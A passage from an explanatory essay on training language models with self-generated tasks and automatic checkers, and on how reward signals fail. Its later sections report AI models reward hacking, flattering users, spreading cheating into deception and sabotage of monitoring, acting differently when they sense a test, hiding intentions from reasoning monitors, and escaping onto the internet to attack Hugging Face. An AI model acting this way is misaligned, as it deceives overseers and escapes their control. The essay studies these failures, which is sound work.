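| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 33.8% | 43.9% |

This model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 42.6% before training, so even the worst result in the table is an improvement. In the researchers' own comparison after three rounds, R-Zero also beat Absolute Zero on mathematics, by 49.9% to 46.4%, but it had the advantage of practising on mathematics questions. Over a short run, practising on relevant questions with doubtful labels can evidently raise a test score more than practising on less relevant ones with exact labels.

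The main results come from the third round, just before the score fell. Falling label quality explains only part of the decline, because a model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse while about 71% of its labels were still correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated material also reduces a model's diversity. Larger models lasted longer before declining in their experiments, but He and colleagues found that larger models tended to collapse sooner when voting on a fixed set of problems. A developer needs tests with known answers to tell when to stop training.

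### Proofs checked by Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its kernel, a small trusted program, checks every logical step of a proof, so a model can't earn a reward with an argument that merely looks convincing. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof.

The system works much like AlphaZero. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests the next proof step and predicts how many steps remain, and a tree search uses both to explore possible proofs. Each step costs one point, which rewards short proofs. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof relied heavily on human work before reinforcement learning (RL) began:

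1. The network learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. A Gemini-based model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements.
4. In the RL stage, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove those statements, using about 80,000 chip-days of computing.

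AlphaProof needed this large and varied collection because mathematics, unlike Go, has no single starting position from which a program can reach every problem. The translations did not have to be accurate, because Lean can check a proof or disproof of a statement even if it differs from the original problem.

Hubert and colleagues call pretraining "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller collection of formal proofs. RL then took the system far beyond imitation. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, the results depended on how much computing AlphaProof could use for each problem:

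| Average computing per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% |
| 12 chip-hours | 43.7% |
| 50 chip-days | 53.9% |
| 500 chip-days | 58.3% |

The last two results include further RL on variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions. Zuo and colleagues also trained a model during the test but relied on majority votes, while every AlphaProof success had to pass Lean's check.

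At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. It took two to three days on each. Together with a geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. This step mattered because Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

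*Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that the approach has since been used outside competitions, with a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, autonomously solving several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### Correct proofs of useless theorems

A perfect proof checker doesn't ensure that a theorem is worth proving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found this when they ran self-play much longer than earlier researchers had. They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover to solve as many of 3,323 Lean problems as possible. For each unsolved problem, a copy of the model, called the Conjecturer, wrote a simpler related theorem for the prover to practise on.

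When the Conjecturer's reward depended only on difficulty, it learned to write long, convoluted theorems. More than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or". Although Lean checked every proof correctly, the theorems were hard enough to earn the reward but did not help with the target problems.

The solution was a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. If the prover solves the theorem in a share $s$ of its attempts, the Conjecturer's reward before rescaling is

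$$r = (1 - s) \times \text{Guide score}$$

or zero if the theorem is unsolved or among the easiest 30% in its batch. Suppose the prover solves a theorem once in eight attempts. With a Guide score of 0.9, the reward is 0.79. If the theorem is just as hard but convoluted, and the Guide gives it 0.1, the reward is 0.09.

With the Guide, the method passed the projected ceiling of ordinary RL in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own projected ceiling was 7% higher. After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter prover did with four attempts per problem. But the small model had many more attempts, 6.3 million in total, or about 1,900 per target problem if attempts on practice theorems are counted. The comparison with ordinary RL is more informative because both methods started from the same model and worked on the same problems.

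During a long trial run, the researchers repeatedly read the generated theorems and changed the Guide's instructions to penalise the faults they found. They kept the Guide fixed during training so that its standards could not change as the Conjecturer's theorems changed.

*CompassPlay* (2026) proposes a different remedy on the same problems. It rewards the author of a practice theorem if training on that theorem would change the prover in a similar direction to training on a proof Lean has already verified. This measures a theorem's effect on learning more directly than its difficulty does.

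### Documents, measurements and observed results

Existing documents can also provide a check on a model's output. The rewards for predicting text, described earlier, work this way because the next word or passage is already on the page. He and colleagues describe several other methods. One collects questions and answers on subjects such as law and physics from the web and turns them into multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. Another rewards a model for reconstructing the original input from its own output.

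These rewards cover more subjects than code and formal proofs, but they are less reliable. A document can be wrong, and a model that copied a sentence instead of translating it could reconstruct the original perfectly. A reconstruction reward therefore needs some other check that the model did the task.

Self-set tasks have also spread beyond text. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one copy of a model invents a visual question, another writes code that draws the picture, and a third answers the question. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar loop to train agents that search for information.

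Laboratory measurements could check a model's work in chemistry or biology, and agreement between models could not change the results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their method, Absolute Zero, could eventually be applied to scientific experiments. The number of attempts needed would be a serious obstacle, as it is for other real-world practice, since Bailey and colleagues' main run used 6.3 million. Measurements also vary when repeated, and Absolute Zero rejects any program whose output varies between runs.

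An agent can also learn from the results of its actions without a reward, as the padlock model did. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applies this idea to language agents, which try actions and train on what happens next. For example, an agent that enters an impossible date in a booking form can learn to predict the error message. The message comes from the website, not the agent. But it doesn't show which trip the user wanted, so the agent still needs a person's instructions or examples to know which results to aim for.

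### Written rubrics where no program can check

Many kinds of work have no quick and reliable check. The value of a lesson may become clear only years later, and a careful review of a contract takes a lawyer hours. Readers disagree about whether a story is good. Huang and colleagues accept that their method would be hard to apply to creative writing or conversation, and Hubert and colleagues call mathematical taste an open question. Even in programming, tests can show that code works but not whether another person could maintain it.

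One substitute is a rubric, a written list of standards that a model applies to each answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics for proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. A rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor gaps scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs by these standards, and the researchers trained a verifier to match the mathematicians' scores.

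A verifier rewarded only for matching the scores could correctly give a proof 0 while inventing the fault. The mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a second checker on those grades. Adding the second checker's feedback to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as rated by the second checker, from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier scored proofs as accurately as before.

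The model that writes the proofs has to grade itself as well. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76 \times (\text{proof score}) + 0.24 \times (\text{accuracy of self-grade}) \times (\text{quality of self-criticism})$$

If the self-criticism is of perfect quality whenever the self-grade is right, the possible rewards are:

| Proof | Self-grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rigorous | 0 | 0.76 |
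| Fundamentally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 1 | 0 |

The model receives more reward for admitting a flaw in its proof than for hiding it, and the most for correcting it. Without this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the system's own grading. For the hardest problems, the model kept 64 candidate proofs and checked each one 64 times. If the checks are independent and each has a 10% chance of catching a particular flaw, all 64 miss it only about 0.1% of the time, but repetition does not help with flaws that none of the checks can detect.

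In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the model replaced the mathematicians' grades, and the researchers confirmed that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. Two rounds are too few to show that the verifier would stay accurate indefinitely. Mathematics also suits a rubric well, because experts largely agree on whether a proof is valid. Experts differ on the standards for a novel or a business plan, so success with proofs is weak evidence that a model could reliably apply a rubric to either.

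### What people still supplied

All these systems reduced the amount of human labelling, but people still made the main design choices:

| System | Starting point | Source of tasks | Checker | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained Qwen and Llama models | Three exercise formats and a one-line seed program | Python | A set number of training steps |
| R-Zero | Pretrained models, mainly Qwen | A prompt asking for competition mathematics | Majority vote | Third round, for the headline scores |
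| AlphaProof | Network pretrained on code and mathematics, then on human proofs | About 1 million existing problems | Lean | About 80,000 chip-days of RL |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Pretrained DeepSeek model | 17,503 contest problems | Verifier trained on experts' grades | For each proof search, 64 passed checks or 16 rounds |
| Self-play with the Guide | Prover already trained by RL | 3,323 existing problems | Lean for proofs, the Guide's rubric for new theorems | About 200 rounds |

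The word "zero" in several of these names refers only to the problems and answers used in the final stage of training, not the text from which the starting model learned. Absolute Zero could have run without its seed program, which returns its input unchanged, but it needed a model that could already write Python.

People may next hand over the task format to the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model could learn how to turn its proposals into checkable tasks. It would then have some control over what counts as success, so people would have to make sure it couldn't earn more reward by choosing tasks with weak checks.

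## How reward signals have failed in training and in use

Tasks with weak checks are one case of a wider problem. Designers have to train on something they can measure, such as a test result or a rating, instead of what they care about. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### Too much of an imperfect reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in RLHF. Because paying people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models to predict the labels. They then trained a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the answers were really improving.

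At first both scores rose. Then the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score, which counted as the true one, began to fall. This is overoptimisation. Under RL the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, a measure of how far training has moved it. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the curve looks like this:

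| Distance from the starting model, $d$ | True score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2.7 | 1.4 (the peak) |
| 5 | 1.0 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.5 |

Part of the problem is noise. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error that varies just as much, an answer that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better on average, because picking high scores also picks errors that happened to raise the score. But simple noise like this never makes the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after extra length has stopped helping.

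Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model helped no more than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their settings. Fresh human judgements look more promising. If the model in the table covered a distance of 5 in two equal stages, with a new reward model for the second, its true score would be 2.7 instead of 1.0, according to the formula. This assumes that the formula's constants stay the same in both stages, which the researchers did not test.

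The curve has held up since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits DPO and similar methods. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, then worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of feedback. In their simplified model, it is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

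where $K$ is the KL divergence that training may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread in true quality and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. If $p$ is 1, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take a trillion. A formula of this shape fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the role of the human judges. The bound applies to comparisons chosen in advance, so it leaves room for fresh judgements of the answers a model has begun to give.

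### Flattery in GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause this. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In a made-up example, the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer earns more reward until users' ratings carry 60% of the weight, and beyond that training favours flattery.

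OpenAI's tests missed the problem. None of its launch checks tested for flattery, and the new model did well on the other automatic tests. In a trial, a small share of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user results. The trial was a poor check because it relied on users' approval, as the new reward did, and if users tend to approve of flattery, both will favour it.

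OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. By then the update had reached a service with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company added tests for flattery to its launch process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when its metrics look good.

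The episode is the nearest thing to a large trial of one part of Silver and Sutton's proposal. They could fairly reply that a thumbs-up records how a user felt about an answer, while they want to measure how the advice turned out. But their design relies on users' satisfaction to correct a bad reward, and in this case users' satisfaction helped to hide the problem.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

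Flattery was a fault in the behaviour that the reward measured. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more worrying failure, which spread to other behaviour. Its researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by RL in coding environments from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the model also engaged in far more deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research, none of which the training was meant to produce.

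Ordinary RLHF removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only chats would have thought the problem solved. Preventing the cheating worked, as did safety training on a wider range of tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, also worked. The model still cheats, but it is no longer disobeying anyone, and the other misbehaviour mostly doesn't appear. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why this works and that later tests have found gaps in the method.

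*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern in a separate experiment. Misalignment rose as models began to hack their rewards, and inoculation prompts kept it close to the level of models that never learned to hack. The researchers also sought the same protection by training a model on documents stating that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model came to affirm this even under hostile questioning, but the belief did not protect it from misalignment.

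Cheating also carries over to new tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a version of the number puzzle Countdown that allowed cheating, then tested them on ordinary programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of exploiting the tests rose from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B stayed at 3% after supervised training and reached 17% only after RL. Giving a model a good character first may not be enough to prevent cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that such training did not prevent reward hacking in a 20-billion-parameter model.

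### How often current models cheat

Cheating rates differ widely among 2026 models. The AI safety firm Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of the 20 models, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

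A model may take fewer shortcuts in a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment designed to encourage shortcuts, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. Adding the same line lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

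The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity tests, although every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* suggests that the details of training, including alignment training, matter more than capability. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports this with results from older models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, had the highest cheating rate, 13.9%, while Claude Opus 4.5's was zero. Heavy RL may encourage cheating, but the rest of a model's training can evidently suppress it, at least on a given test.

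Cheating also makes it harder to tell what RL has achieved. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Rogero reports that the company behind the coding tool Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark and judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful ones. Some of the benchmark progress that people credit to better reasoning could instead come from cheating like this.

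### Changing the reward instead of earning it

A system may also be able to increase its reward by influencing how people or programs compute it, which is called reward tampering. Byrnes gives the example of a fitness agent that interferes with a wristband. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 a day for doing its job. It could instead spend five days without reward gaining control of its performance record, then give itself 1.0 a day. Over ten days, doing the job yields 6 and tampering yields 5. Over 100 days, the totals are 60 and 95. In this example, tampering yields more if the agent plans more than 12.5 days ahead. Tampering is therefore a particular danger with the long-term agents that Silver and Sutton want.

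Tom Everitt and colleagues formalised the problem in 2017 by separating the true reward from the reward an agent observes. They proved that no learning method can guarantee good results if there is no limit on how the observed reward can be wrong. An agent that always sees a reward of 1 cannot tell from that number whether it is doing well or has broken the sensor. It needs extra information, such as evidence about a situation that doesn't pass through the sensor in question. Their result covers the worst case, though, and designers usually know something about which measurements to trust.

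The theory also leaves open whether a trained model would try to tamper. Alex Turner has argued that reward is a tool for changing a model and need not become its goal. A model can act in ways that earn reward without representing reward, much as AlphaZero learned good moves without representing the program that scored its games. This is a good argument against the view that RL automatically makes reward a model's goal. It is weaker once a model has happened to tamper during training, because RL will then reinforce the tampering whatever the model's goal was.

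Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how far a real model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader wants. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took saved versions of o3 from an RL run without safety training. They trained copies of each on invented documents about what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership prefers. Then they gave the copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise. The table shows how often they broke it:

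| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as RL continued. Turner is still right that a model does not have to care about its reward, but this model increasingly acted on its beliefs about the grader. The experiment does not show whether the model valued approval for its own sake or whether it would have tampered with the grader.

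Events in 2026 came closer to that. By Rogero's account, OpenAI models exploited an internal company system for over two months during training. OpenAI closed the gaps it found and continued training. Days later the models got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. They seem to have been looking for answers rather than trying to control the reward. But an agent that can break into the systems around a test may also be able to reach the program that scores it.

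### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

A self-rewarding model does not need to break into anything to influence its judge, because training changes both at once. The two also tend to be wrong about the same things. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of making a certain mistake in an answer, and its judge has a 10% chance of making it when checking. If the correlation between them is $\rho$, the chance that both go wrong is

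$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q) \qquad \text{with } q = 0.1$$

If a model and its judge each err on 10% of answers, the judge accepts a wrong answer 1% of the time when their errors are independent. This rises to 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 10% at a correlation of 1, where the judge catches no errors. RL then makes matters worse by reinforcing the wrong answers that the judge accepts. The collapses that He and colleagues saw under internal rewards are an extreme case.

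Freezing the judge prevented most of the damage in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. But every small reward model in Gao and colleagues' study was frozen too, and the true score still eventually fell, because a frozen judge keeps its mistakes and the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

Using a different model as the judge should lower the correlation only somewhat, because reward models tend to correlate substantially with each other, as Gao and colleagues warn. Mistakes can also pass between models through training data. Rogero recounts that earlier in 2026, an OpenAI reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. OpenAI then trained later models on the resulting text, and several of them mentioned goblins excessively. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which combining several reward models, or scoring cautiously where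 their estimates are uncertain, reduced overoptimisation.

Developers can also check how a model reached its answer. Thaman found that 72% of reward-hacking episodes came with an explicit written justification, which a monitor could catch. But AISI found that models often wrote nothing about their cheating. When asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so asking a model about its behavior is not a reliable check. AISI's separate monitoring model, which read both the actions and the reasoning, worked better, but AISI still reviews transcripts by hand. It is also safer to use a monitor to detect cheating than to use its judgments as a reward in training. Rogero reports that when researchers trained a model against a monitor of its reasoning, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

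Human audits are the most independent check, provided that nobody trains on the results. They worked well in the cases above. Expert testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, though the user trial had not revealed a problem. With Fable 5.2, peralice at first thought that the automatic grader had made a mistake, because the model's account of its work sounded so honest. A closer look showed that the account did not match the code. But audits are slow. If cheating occurs in 1% of runs, people would have to read about 300 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and they would have to recognise it when they saw it. If it occurs in 0.1% of runs, they would have to read about 3,000.

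These remedies fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. A frozen judge from a different model family could supply the reward for a limited amount of training, and people could then audit a sample and relabel answers before the next stage. Such a system would be only partly self-rewarding.

### Whether to avoid reinforcement learning

Some AI safety writers would rather not train models on results. They would keep pretrained models, with light RLHF, and improve their performance with tools and well-designed prompts. Pretraining doesn't reward a model for fooling a checker, but RL on hard problems reinforces whatever led to a high score, including plans nobody foresaw and written reasoning that misrepresents how the model got its answer.

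In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed and imperfect objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe if the system is capable enough. Simple or even random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This supports limiting how hard any system optimises, whether or not it uses RL.

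Dropping RL would not be enough to prevent these failures. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they left the language model unchanged and picked the highest-scoring of many answers. Rogero gives the example of a medical model, trained by supervised learning to detect pneumonia, that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the scan. A developer who avoided RL but trained on text from RL-trained models could also inherit their habits, as the goblin example suggests.

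A developer who gave up gains like R1-Zero's would have to accept a much weaker system or wait for better pretraining, and competitors probably wouldn't wait.

There is also a safety argument for RL. RL-trained models do much of their reasoning in writing, which people can read. A model that reached the same level by pretraining alone would probably do more of its reasoning inside the network, since Wang and colleagues found that the ability to answer without written reasoning improves with pretraining. But RL has this advantage only if the written reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing, and in AISI's tests it often left out the cheating.
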